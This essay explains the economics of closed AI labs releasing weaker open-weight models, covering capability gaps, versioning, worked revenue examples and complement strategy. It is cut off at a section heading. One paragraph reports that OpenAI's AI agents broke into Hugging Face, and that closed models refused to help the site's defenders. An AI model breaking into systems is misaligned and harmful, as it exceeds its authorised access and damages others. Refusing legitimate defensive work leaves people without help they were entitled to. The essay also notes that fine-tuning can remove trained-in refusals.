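# Why closed AI labs release open-weight models below their frontier, and how they decide where to stop

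## What a sub-frontier open-weight release is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that users can reach only through its owner's products or programming interface. The best-performing American models are all closed, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the analyst firm RedMonk. Several of the companies that own them also release open-weight models that are clearly weaker than the best models they sell. These are called sub-frontier releases because the frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given date. A company's reasons for releasing a model affect how capable it wants that model to be. If it wants developers to build on its work, the model has to be good enough to be useful to them, but if it is worried about its paid sales, it has a reason to limit the model's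 capability.

### Weights, and what a download permits

A language model is a fairly short program together with a very long list of numbers. The program turns text into numbers, combines them with the list, layer after layer, and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. Training starts with arbitrary values in the list and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The finished numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they hold whatever the model has learned, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 has 117 billion parameters, which fit on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

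A paying customer of a closed model never receives that file. The customer sends text to the owner's API (application programming interface), the owner's computers run the model, and the API returns the answer. The owner charges by the token, a word fragment of the kind models read and write. Because every request goes through the owner's systems, the owner can log it or refuse it. The owner can also raise the price, retire the model, or give some customers access to abilities that others don't get. Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began with business customers in a trusted-access programme and put tighter limits on some advanced cybersecurity abilities.

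People who download a model can use it without going through its developer. A bank or hospital can run it on its own machines so that no confidential text leaves the building. Before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI tried out this kind of use with partners including the telecoms company Orange. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can teach a model to handle an insurer's paperwork, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and OpenAI acknowledged that adversaries might do this with gpt-oss.

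Most people who use open-weight models do not own the hardware to run the larger ones, so companies such as Fireworks and Together AI run them on their own servers and charge by the token. These hosts compete with one another and sometimes with the developer. The developer cannot recall the weights once it has published them, because deleting its copy from a download site does not disable the copies other people have already downloaded.

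### Open weights and open source

None of this makes a model open source, though people often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) calls Muse Glimmer, a family of laptop-sized models from Meta, open source. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few well-known models qualify. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the chipmaker publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them.

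With the weights alone, a competitor can run and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and learns only part of what it would need to make a better one. The lab therefore keeps most of its method for making the next model, which helps explain why it might be willing to release the weights of this one.

Licences differ in the conditions they set. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work, so OpenAI collects no royalty when a host sells access to gpt-oss. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, which it released in October 2026. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to that model need a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI included a similar requirement in its licence for Kimi K3. It is unclear how binding such terms are, because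 courts have tested few of them and, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

### Model tiers

Labs sell a range of models, from an expensive flagship down to cheaper ones for routine work. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Wu. Within the month, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, advertised as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of those prices. Many customers need nothing better than the cheaper model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes a start-up founder who said that companies using frontier models for every task were "chartering a jet to cross the street". Open-weight models compete for this routine work. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, which routes requests to many different models, showing that the open-weight share of traffic rose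 from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Developers who use such a router probably shop around more than most, so the share across the whole market may well be lower.

Developers often make their smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. RedMonk lists Anthropic's Haiku as distilled from its larger Opus, Google's Gemma from Gemini, and Meta's Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Developers use distillation both for models they sell, such as Haiku, and for models they give away, such as Gemma, so the technique doesn't determine how a model is released.

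OpenAI said the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, then its small paid model for problems that need step-by-step reasoning, on core reasoning tests. It said the paid models in its API were still the better choice for developers who wanted to work with images and other media, use built-in tools or integrate closely with OpenAI's platform. On 7 August 2025, two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced the generation of models that included o4-mini.

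### Three gaps, in points and in months

How far gpt-oss was below the frontier depends on which models one compares, and people arguing about open models often switch between comparisons. The in-house gap is between a lab's open model and the best model the same lab sells or holds. The rival gap is between that open model and the best open model from anyone else. The open–closed gap is between the best open model and the best closed model, whoever made them.

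A single scale helps to keep these apart. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index the gaps around gpt-oss-120b looked like this in the week of its release, with Qwen3-235B Thinking, published by the Chinese company Alibaba eleven days earlier, as the open rival:

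| Gap | Models compared, with scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | gpt-oss-120b (140.8), GPT-5 (150.0) | 9.2 |
| Rival | gpt-oss-120b (140.8), Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.8) | 5.0, with OpenAI's model behind |
| Open–closed | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.8), GPT-5 (150.0) | 4.2 |

The in-house gap here is the sum of the rival gap and the open–closed gap, because GPT-5 was the top model in both the in-house and open–closed comparisons. More than half of the in-house gap was capability that Alibaba had already released in an open model, so the in-house figure alone greatly overstates how much OpenAI held back from the world. The scores are estimates, though, and the range for gpt-oss-120b is wide, from about 135 to 148. That range includes the central estimates for Qwen and o4-mini (146.9), so the index does not refute OpenAI's claim of near parity with o4-mini, even though the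 central estimate for gpt-oss-120b is six points lower.

The gaps also change for different reasons. A lab sets its in-house gap when it chooses what to publish, and widens it whenever it releases a stronger paid model. Two days before GPT-5's release, OpenAI's o3 was only 6.5 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Competitors can suddenly change the rival gap, and no single company controls the open–closed gap.

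Differences in points are only comparable within one index. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model five points behind the best closed one on Epoch's index and three points behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Gaps in months are easier to compare. The capability lag is the time from when a closed model first reached an open model's score to the open model's release. By OpenAI's own comparison with o4-mini, on sale since 16 April 2025, gpt-oss-120b was a little under four months behind. Epoch's central estimates put it more than seven months behind, because OpenAI's o1, dated 17 December 2024, already scored 142.8, at least as high as gpt-oss-120b.

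The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date at which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. To allow for error, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. The average lag was four months, or eight points. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average would have been six months.

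A lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one fixed set of tests is a poor way to compare models over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Lag figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. Labs may reach a given score months earlier with a model they keep to themselves, so a published in-house gap is best read as a minimum.

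### Who publishes what

OpenAI, Google and Meta release open-weight models weaker than their best. OpenAI's main example is still gpt-oss, its only entry in Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models, and Google has Gemma. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open after the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary. Anthropic releases no open-weight models. Chinese labs such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai release models close to their best, although Alibaba has made some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, available only through an API. Amazon joined the labs releasing open-weight models on 1 December 2026 with Ergo. A year earlier, according to RedMonk, the head of its cloud business had told analysts that he would not give away something he had spent billions to build.

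### Stated motives, inferred motives and side effects

Companies readily give reasons for their releases. OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss would lower barriers for emerging markets and for organisations that cannot afford paid models, and that capable open models made in the United States would help spread democratic AI. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models to challenge China's. These stated motives may be sincere, but they seldom explain why a lab releases one model and not the next one up. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta's reason is that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", which, taken literally, is a reason to publish Muse Wonder too.

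An inferred motive is one that an observer deduces from what a firm does, including what else it sells and the size, timing and terms of its model releases. RedMonk infers that Nvidia publishes models to sell hardware, and that the growing delays before companies release weights, which once came mostly from safety reviews, are now more likely commercial. Such inferences don't rely on a firm's public relations, but several motives can predict the same act. Anthropic has consistently said that it worries about the danger of releasing powerful models without guardrails. RedMonk accepts that the company believes this, but also sees a clear commercial incentive. Either motive would explain why Anthropic releases no open weights. Telling them apart requires a case where they would lead to different decisions, such as a harmless model that would compete with a paid product, or one that threatens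 no sales but could help an attacker.

A release can also have effects that nobody intended. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, in July 2026, the site's staff asked leading closed models for help with the defence. The models refused because of their built-in safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai, as RedMonk recounts. This was a real benefit of open weights and good publicity for Z.ai, but Z.ai clearly didn't publish GLM for that purpose. It is easier to mistake an effect for a motive when the company might plausibly have wanted the benefit. For example, engineers who learned their trade on a firm's free model may later apply to work there, but this alone is no evidence that the firm released the model in order to recruit. Better evidence would be a decision that makes little sense otherwise, such as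 publishing a stronger model than the firm's other interests called for because the researchers it hoped to hire would have ignored a weaker one.

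## How protecting paid sales limits what is given away

A lab that gives away a model may lose paying customers to it, an effect called cannibalisation. How much the lab could lose depends on why it sells several models at different prices.

### Why sellers offer weaker versions

In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its existing one. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) reports that *PC Magazine* found the two machines identical, except that the cheaper one contained a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow it down. Offices that needed speed kept paying the full price, and IBM could also sell to people who would never have paid it.

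Economists call this versioning. A seller offers different qualities at different prices, and buyers choose among them according to how much they value quality. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) points to many such cases and shows that versioning can leave the seller and every kind of buyer better off.

Adding a weaker version doesn't always raise profit. In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee (2007) worked out when it does for a seller whose two versions cost the same to make. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full version, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the weaker one, and *c* the cost of supplying either. The weaker version raises profit if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. This means that the buyers who value the full version most lose the largest share of that value, net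 of cost, if they take the weaker one. If all buyers lose the same share, the weaker version adds nothing to profit, because the seller gives up at least as much on the buyers who would pay most as it gains from the rest.

AI models probably meet this condition. A company translating product listings may not notice the difference between a good model and the best one, but a team with a bug that only the best model can fix gets little from a weaker one. Labs would also have some reason to sell smaller models anyway, because they are cheaper to run, whereas IBM's slowed-down printer was no cheaper to make.

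In the same analysis, a buyer will pay at most *v* − λ(*v*) more for the best version than for the weaker one, because that is the extra value it brings. If the seller makes the weaker version free, it also has to lower the price of the best version, or buyers of the best version will switch to the free one.

### A market of 500 firms

Suppose a lab has a frontier model and a mid-tier model, and running either costs nothing. A hundred firms with hard tasks value the frontier model at 100 and the mid-tier model at 40. Another 400 firms have routine tasks and value either model at 20. Each firm uses one model.

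With only the frontier model on sale, the lab earns 10,000, either by charging 100 and selling only to the hard-task firms or by charging 20 and selling to everyone. It earns more by selling both models. The lab charges 20 for the mid-tier model, which the routine firms buy. A hard-task firm would gain 20 by buying the mid-tier model at that price, so the frontier model has to offer it a gain of at least 20 too. The lab can therefore charge 80 for the frontier model, and total revenue is 16,000. Revenue rises because routine firms lose nothing by using the weaker model. If they valued it at 8, losing the same 60% of the value as the hard-task firms do, selling both models would earn 10,000, no more than selling the frontier model alone.

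Now suppose the lab gives the mid-tier model away. The routine firms stop paying. The hard-task firms can get 40 of value for free, so the lab can charge them only 60 for the frontier model. Revenue falls by 10,000 to 6,000, with 8,000 of the loss coming from mid-tier sales and 2,000 from the lower frontier price.

If a rival has already released a free model as good as the lab's mid-tier one, the lab earns 6,000 whether or not it publishes its own mid-tier model. If the rival's model is slightly worse, worth 35 to hard-task firms and 18 to routine ones, the lab can still sell its mid-tier model for 2. A hard-task firm would gain 38 by buying it, so the lab can charge 62 for its frontier model and earn 7,000 in total. Publishing the mid-tier model would then cost the lab 1,000.

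| Free models on the market | Mid-tier price | Frontier price | Lab's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 16,000 |
| The lab's mid-tier model, a rival's equal, or both | 0 | 60 | 6,000 |
| A rival's slightly worse model | 2 | 62 | 7,000 |
| A better model from the lab, worth 70 to hard-task firms | 0 | 30 | 3,000 |

In the last row, the lab goes further than its rival and publishes an open model that the hard-task firms value at 70. It can then charge only 30 for the frontier model, and its revenue halves from 6,000 to 3,000.

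### The predicted release threshold

A lab's release threshold is the highest capability at which it will publish weights. In this market, the lab can publish any model up to the level of the best rival open model without losing revenue. Beyond that level, each unit of value to the hard-task firms reduces the lab's revenue by 100. So a lab that wants to protect its sales should set its threshold near the best rival open model and raise it when that model improves. If the rival published a model worth 70 to the hard-task firms, the lab's revenue would fall to 3,000 whatever it did, and it could then publish an equally good model without losing more revenue.

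The quality of the lab's own best model does not affect how much the lab loses by releasing a stronger open model. Suppose the lab improved its frontier model until hard-task firms valued it at 150. It would earn 11,000 with a free mid-tier model on the market and 8,000 if it published the stronger open model, so the stronger release would still cost it 3,000. A lab that published a stronger open model every time its frontier advanced, whatever its rivals were doing, would therefore have some motive other than protecting paid sales.

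Protecting sales limits what a lab releases but gives it no reason to release anything. In the example, a release that costs the lab nothing also earns it nothing, so the lab must expect some other benefit. If that benefit is large enough, the lab may release a model more capable than the rival's.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tested something close to this prediction on 86 language models from before 2025, measuring quality by MMLU, a test of general knowledge scored out of 100. For every ten points by which a model beat the best open model of its day, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Once Habibi accounted for that lead, the model's absolute score made no measurable difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other companies in a similar position. The link between a model's lead and its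 release fits the example's prediction, but it is a correlation, and developers who already intended to sell a model may have spent more on making it good.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) instead assume that the cost of openness rises exponentially as a model approaches the frontier, because better models earn more when sold. While open rivals are far behind, this rule is hard to distinguish from the one in the example, since any model near the frontier is also far ahead of those rivals. If an open rival catches up, however, a release near the frontier costs nothing under the example's rule but more than ever under Jamison and Yu's. Their study can't show which rule is right, because they assumed the rising cost and chose its size to fit the openness they observed. Using those costs, they estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of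 its immediate costs, so longer-term benefits would have to make up the rest.

### Choosing what to leave out

A lab can also protect its sales by choosing which abilities the free model has. According to McAfee, the ideal weaker version is as useful as possible to buyers who would pay little and as useless as possible to those who would pay a lot. If the hard-task firms valued the free mid-tier model at only 20, as everyone else does, the lab could keep charging 80 for the frontier model and earn 8,000 instead of 6,000.

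OpenAI's gpt-oss models fit this description fairly well. They handle only text, as VentureBeat noted, unlike OpenAI's paid models. But OpenAI may just as well have limited them to text to release a simpler model sooner.

OpenAI also limited what competitors could learn from the weights. Before the release, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the architecture (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that other companies releasing open weights did much the same. If this is right, the sales a lab risks are mostly those it could lose directly to the released model.

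### How much work needs the best model

The example puts four in five firms in the routine group. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined real demand, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while role-play and translation went to much weaker ones. When use is ranked by the model's measured intelligence, even the 90th percentile was well below the best model available. Customers had therefore already decided against the best model for most of the traffic in both datasets.

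An investor told Axios in July 2026 that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). That is a guess about queries, and revenue may be split differently. In the example, the routine firms are 80% of the customers but bring in half the revenue when the lab sells both models.

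Firms also don't stay in the routine group forever. Over 2025, the median intelligence of the models used on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes these figures from a 2026 journal version of the study by Demirer and colleagues. As prices fell, firms bought better models. A mid-tier model that satisfies them in January may look dated by December, and by then the lab has fewer sales to lose by giving it away.

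*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of mid-tier models halves about every 1.55 years, and that of the cheapest tier every 1.10 years. Mid-tier prices therefore fall by just over a third in a year, so a lab can reduce the revenue it gives up by waiting to release a model.

### Whether customers switch

Unlike the firms in the example, many real customers in 2025 did not switch as soon as the free model was the better deal. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet consistently handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also found that closed models received nearly 80% of tokens, although open ones reached about 90% of their performance at 87% lower cost. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle and Yue attribute this partly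 to misunderstandings, such as the belief that using an open model makes a company's private data public. Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers pay for, and switching takes work.

Customers were slow to switch even between companies hosting the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that a price 1% lower on a given day was associated with only slightly more than 1% higher use. If customers don't quickly switch to a cheaper copy of the model they already use, a free model is unlikely to eliminate a lab's paid sales in its first weeks.

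Customers can also use cheap new models for new work. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both became popular on OpenRouter without immediately reducing the use of other models, whereas new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet drew their users mainly from older versions of Sonnet. All of these models are closed, so they are only indirect evidence about free ones. They suggest that a lab's own open model may be a closer substitute for its paid models than an equally capable rival is, because customers have already adapted their prompts and software to that lab's models. If so, matching the best rival would lose the lab some paid sales, contrary to the example, and the lab should set its threshold a little lower.

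By mid-2026 many OpenRouter customers were switching to open-weight models. The investor Tunguz calculated in June that these models handled 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to an open or closed model. A month later, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios.

The effect on spending is much less certain. If open models cost 90% less per token than closed ones, their 69.1% of tokens would account for only about 18% of spending. But Tunguz also found in July that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which would make their share of spending about 66%. OpenRouter is also just under 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and its users are unusual because most are app developers who can change models easily.

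Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price throughout their lives, and that new versions often arrived at the old price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These stable prices are consistent with free models capping frontier prices, because the cap depends on the difference in value between the two models. In the example, if the free model and the frontier model both become worth 20 more to hard-task firms, the frontier price stays at 60. Prices would therefore hold steady if closed models were improving about as fast as their free rivals.

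Labs may instead make some price cuts by releasing new, cheaper products. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which customers who value AI least move to the open model, those who value it most stay with the seller, and the seller lowers prices for the group in between. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, priced far below GPT-6 Astra, could be such a cut, although labs also launch cheaper models for other reasons.

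### Free and paid models side by side

Before gpt-oss launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "we view this as complementary to our other products", VentureBeat reported. He may have meant only that the free and paid models suit different needs. To an economist, "complementary" would mean that a free gpt-oss makes customers want more of the paid service. For example, a company might take on projects it couldn't otherwise afford by running the routine steps on its own copy of gpt-oss and sending the difficult ones to OpenAI.

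In the example, giving away the mid-tier model when there is no free rival costs the lab 10,000. To make up for that loss, the effect would have to double the value that hard-task firms place on the frontier model, from 100 to 200. With the slightly worse rival already on the market, a rise from 100 to 110 would be enough. Brockman's claim was therefore much easier to believe in August 2025, when strong Chinese models were free to download, than it would have been two years earlier. But the rise has to come from the lab's own release. If a rival's free model makes the paid service just as useful as the lab's own free model would, releasing another adds nothing.

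On the same call, OpenAI said that most of its API customers already combined its paid models with open models from other companies, but it declined to give figures. For those customers, gpt-oss would mostly replace another company's free model, which takes no sales from OpenAI. But customers who use several models may still rely mainly on one. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using more than one model sent over 90% of their usage to a single model.

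VentureBeat expected gpt-oss to "almost certainly cut into" use of the paid models. OpenAI's later revenue can't show whether it did, because the company launched GPT-5 the same week, which would have hidden any effect.

### Income from hosting

Running a model costs money even when the weights are free to download, so a lab could in principle give away the weights and charge for running them. Jamison and Yu cite theoretical work by Leisten (2025) showing that openness can pay if services such as hosting are profitable enough.

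But anyone with enough hardware can host an open model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, and 14 open models were available from at least ten of them. If running the mid-tier model costs 5 per firm and competition keeps hosts' prices at 5, the lab earns nothing from hosting. It does gain a little on its frontier model, whose price can rise from 60 to 65 because using the free model now leaves a hard-task firm 35 ahead instead of 40. If the lab could charge routine firms 1 more than other hosts, perhaps for better reliability, it would earn 400 from them, a small part of the 10,000 it loses by releasing the model if no rival has already released a free one.

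Hosting cannot have been much of a motive for OpenAI, which doesn't serve gpt-oss through its own API or ChatGPT. It is a more plausible motive for Alibaba, which sells access to its Qwen models through its own cloud business. A lab can also collect some of the hosts' income through a licence like Meta's for Muse Spark Open.

Hosting may matter more as open models improve. Jamison and Yu found that openness increased adoption less for stronger models, and they suggest this is because fewer people have the hardware to run them. Customers who can't run a model themselves have to pay someone else to host it. This gives a company with its own cloud a reason to release a stronger open model than it would if API sales were its only source of revenue.

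### Losses at the frontier

The example may understate how many customers the lab loses. Every hard-task firm keeps buying the frontier model after a free mid-tier model appears because the lab lowers its price to 60. If the lab kept the price at 80, each of those firms would gain 20 from the frontier model and 40 from the free one, so all of them would switch. Closed labs rarely change the price of an existing model, so they probably do lose some customers to free models.

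Labs may also be selling their best models for work that doesn't need them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that a cheaper model, sometimes costing up to 50 times less, is good enough for many routine tasks. A company that uses a frontier model for everything out of habit might move its routine tasks to an open model once a well-known American lab offers one for free. The lab would then lose frontier sales as well as mid-tier ones, which gives it a reason to make the open model weaker than it would if it were protecting only mid-tier sales.

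Lambert is less worried for the closed labs. In June 2026 he argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that they had begun by charging for the most valuable knowledge work, while the open-model economy would take far longer to develop. If frontier models keep making new, difficult work possible, the labs' sales can grow even as free models take over older tasks. The steady move to more capable models during 2025 supports his view, although it came before open-model use surged in 2026.

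A closed lab cannot stop its rivals from publishing their models, so withholding its own protects only the sales that rival models would not take anyway. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable on key benchmarks, according to Axios. By the logic of the example, closed labs could then publish much stronger models than before without losing many more sales. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and few companies can run it on their own machines. If a closed lab released an equally capable model that fitted on a single chip, it could still lose many paying customers who had not switched to Kimi K3.

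## Making a complementary product cheap

A company has a reason to publish a model if it earns its money from something else that people buy more of when AI models are cheap, but a lab that considers only its model sales does not. Products related in this way are called complements. In his 2002 blog essay *Strategy Letter V*, Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, used the idea to explain why profit-seeking companies fund the development of free software.

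### Spolsky's argument

When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of its complements, the products that go with it. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people fly there, so hotels fill more rooms and can charge more for them. Hotel owners would therefore like flights to be as cheap as possible. When many airlines sell indistinguishable seats, fares fall to the lowest level the airlines can sustain, which barely covers cost. Spolsky calls this the commodity price. A company can push a complement toward that price by making it easier for competitors to enter the market, or by giving away a rival product itself. Spolsky's advice was to "commoditize your complements". *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the same strategy, suggests that he probably took the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), a book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

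IBM followed this strategy with its first PC. It documented how the parts fitted together so that other manufacturers could make memory and graphics cards for it, and cheap add-ins increased demand for PCs. Microsoft then used the same strategy against IBM. It licensed its operating system to IBM without granting exclusive rights, and also sold it to the many companies copying the PC. Competition among them drove down the price of computers, which increased demand for Microsoft's software. By 2002 IBM was spending millions on open-source software. Spolsky argued that this was because IBM was becoming a consulting company, and companies buy consulting along with business software.

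He also warned that users still have to set up free products and learn to work with them. Users of an AI model also need a lot of computing power, so companies that sell chips or rent out computers have an obvious reason to want models to be free.

### A chip seller's profit

Suppose a hundred firms each have one possible AI project that needs one chip and one model. The projects' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a firm goes ahead if its project is worth more than the combined price of the chip and the model. The number of projects that go ahead is 100 minus that combined price. One company sells the chips, which cost it 20 each to make.

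If a model costs 40, the chip seller does best by charging 40 per chip. Twenty firms buy, and the seller makes a profit of 400. If the model becomes free, the best chip price rises to 60, but the number of buyers rises to 40 because each firm pays 60 for the chip and model together instead of 80. The seller's profit rises to 1,600, so it could spend anything less than 1,200 on creating a free model and still earn more than before.

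| Model's price | Extra value from a better model | Chip price | Chips sold | Chip seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 2,500 |

In the last row, the free model improves enough to make every project worth 20 more. If *m* is the model's price and *q* is the extra value from a better model, the chip seller's profit is ((80 + *q* − *m*)/2)². Raising *q* by one therefore increases that profit exactly as much as lowering *m* by one. Once the model is free, only its quality can still improve, and each further unit of quality adds more profit than the one before.

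A company that sells only complements should therefore publish its best model, since it gains nothing by keeping that model to itself. The model may still be mediocre, either because the company can't train a better one or because training one would cost more than the extra chip sales would bring in. If the company publishes only a weaker model than its best, it must have a reason other than selling the complement.

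A lab protecting its sales loses little by publishing a model no better than the best rival open model. The chip seller already earns 1,600 if somebody else's free model is available, so it gains only by publishing a better one.

The argument also holds only if the company's own product is hard to replace. If other chipmakers forced the price of a chip down to its cost of 20, a free model would still double sales from 40 to 80, but profit would stay at zero. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems had made the mistake of helping to make its own hardware interchangeable with everyone else's. Sun sold computers, but it promoted Java, a system that let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine.

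### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia fits the argument best, because anyone running an open model needs chips, whoever trained it, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Spolsky gives a similar example. Transmeta, which made processors, paid Linus Torvalds to work on Linux, the free operating system he had created. The motive would also explain why Nvidia publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models. A company that trains its own model on the data needs far more chips than one that only runs Nvidia's.

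But Nvidia also sells to companies that build closed models. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites a forecast by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that capital spending on technology infrastructure would reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure. Much of that money comes from companies competing to build the most advanced models. These companies might order fewer chips if free models took too much of the revenue they hope for. Nvidia could therefore have a reason to hold back a model that matched its customers' best. This reason doesn't arise in the example because nobody in it buys chips to train models for sale.

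Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, along with storage and other services. Rickard (2021), in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, thought Spolsky's principle explained much of this business. Microsoft had once wanted cheap hardware so it could sell software, but he wrote that hardware was now commoditising software. A bank that runs an open model on rented machines pays the cloud company for the machines, and perhaps for storing the documents the model reads.

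A cloud company can earn money from an open model without having trained it. According to Meta, customers could download the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services on the day it was released. So cloud companies have a strong reason to welcome open models but a weaker one to pay for making them.

All three companies also sell access to closed models, either their own or those of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a free model can cost them sales. Suppose the lab in the earlier market of 500 firms also owned the chip business described here. It would lose 100 in model sales for every unit by which its open model beat the best free rival. The first unit would add only about 40 to its chip profit, so the lab would earn more by just matching the rival, unless its lead were unusually large. If the chip business were five times as large, the first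 unit would add about 200 and later units would add more, so the lab would earn the most by publishing its best model. In this example, releasing a model between those two levels is never the most profitable choice.

Real demand is more complicated, but the comparison shows why a company with a cloud business may still keep some models closed. The decision depends on how much the complement earns relative to the models. Google releases Gemma's weights but keeps its stronger Gemini models closed, which makes sense if it expects to lose more from releasing Gemini than its cloud business would gain.

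### What OpenAI could gain

A complement is harder to find for OpenAI, which earns its money from the models themselves. One possibility is its own frontier model, which customers could use for the hardest steps of a project. Another is the tools that OpenAI provides with its paid models. If it sold those tools for use with any model, cheap models would bring it more customers. But when it launched gpt-oss, OpenAI presented its built-in tools as a reason to choose the paid models instead.

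"Commoditising" can also mean giving away a mid-tier model so that rivals can't charge for theirs. Suppose OpenAI publishes a model as good as the one a rival sells for routine work. The rival loses those sales, but OpenAI doesn't gain them, because the customers now pay neither company for a model. OpenAI loses its own mid-tier sales too. It gains only if the rival, short of money, later trains weaker models or leaves the market, so that OpenAI can charge more. This resembles predatory pricing, in which a company accepts losses now to weaken a competitor and recover the money later. A chip seller profits from a free model straight away and doesn't need any competitor to fail.

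The two mechanisms also lead to different release thresholds. To take away a rival's mid-tier revenue, OpenAI only needs to match the rival's mid-tier model, and releasing anything better would cost it more of its own frontier sales. A company that sells complements would release models stronger than that. OpenAI released gpt-oss at roughly the level of o4-mini and kept the stronger GPT-5 closed, which looks more like an attempt to undercut mid-tier prices than to make a complement cheap.

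But Alibaba had already published Qwen3-235B Thinking, which was also free and scored higher, so gpt-oss could take revenue mainly from rivals whose customers would not use a Chinese model. There may still have been many such customers. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size.

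OpenAI may also have had neither plan. According to Spolsky, Netscape originally gave away its web browser to sell server software, then made the browser open source after Microsoft released a free one. He first called this a pre-emptive move to stop Microsoft from gaining a monopoly. He then admitted that Netscape's managers more likely didn't understand the technology and went along with what their programmers wanted, which happened to suit the company's strategy.

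### Meta's changes of policy

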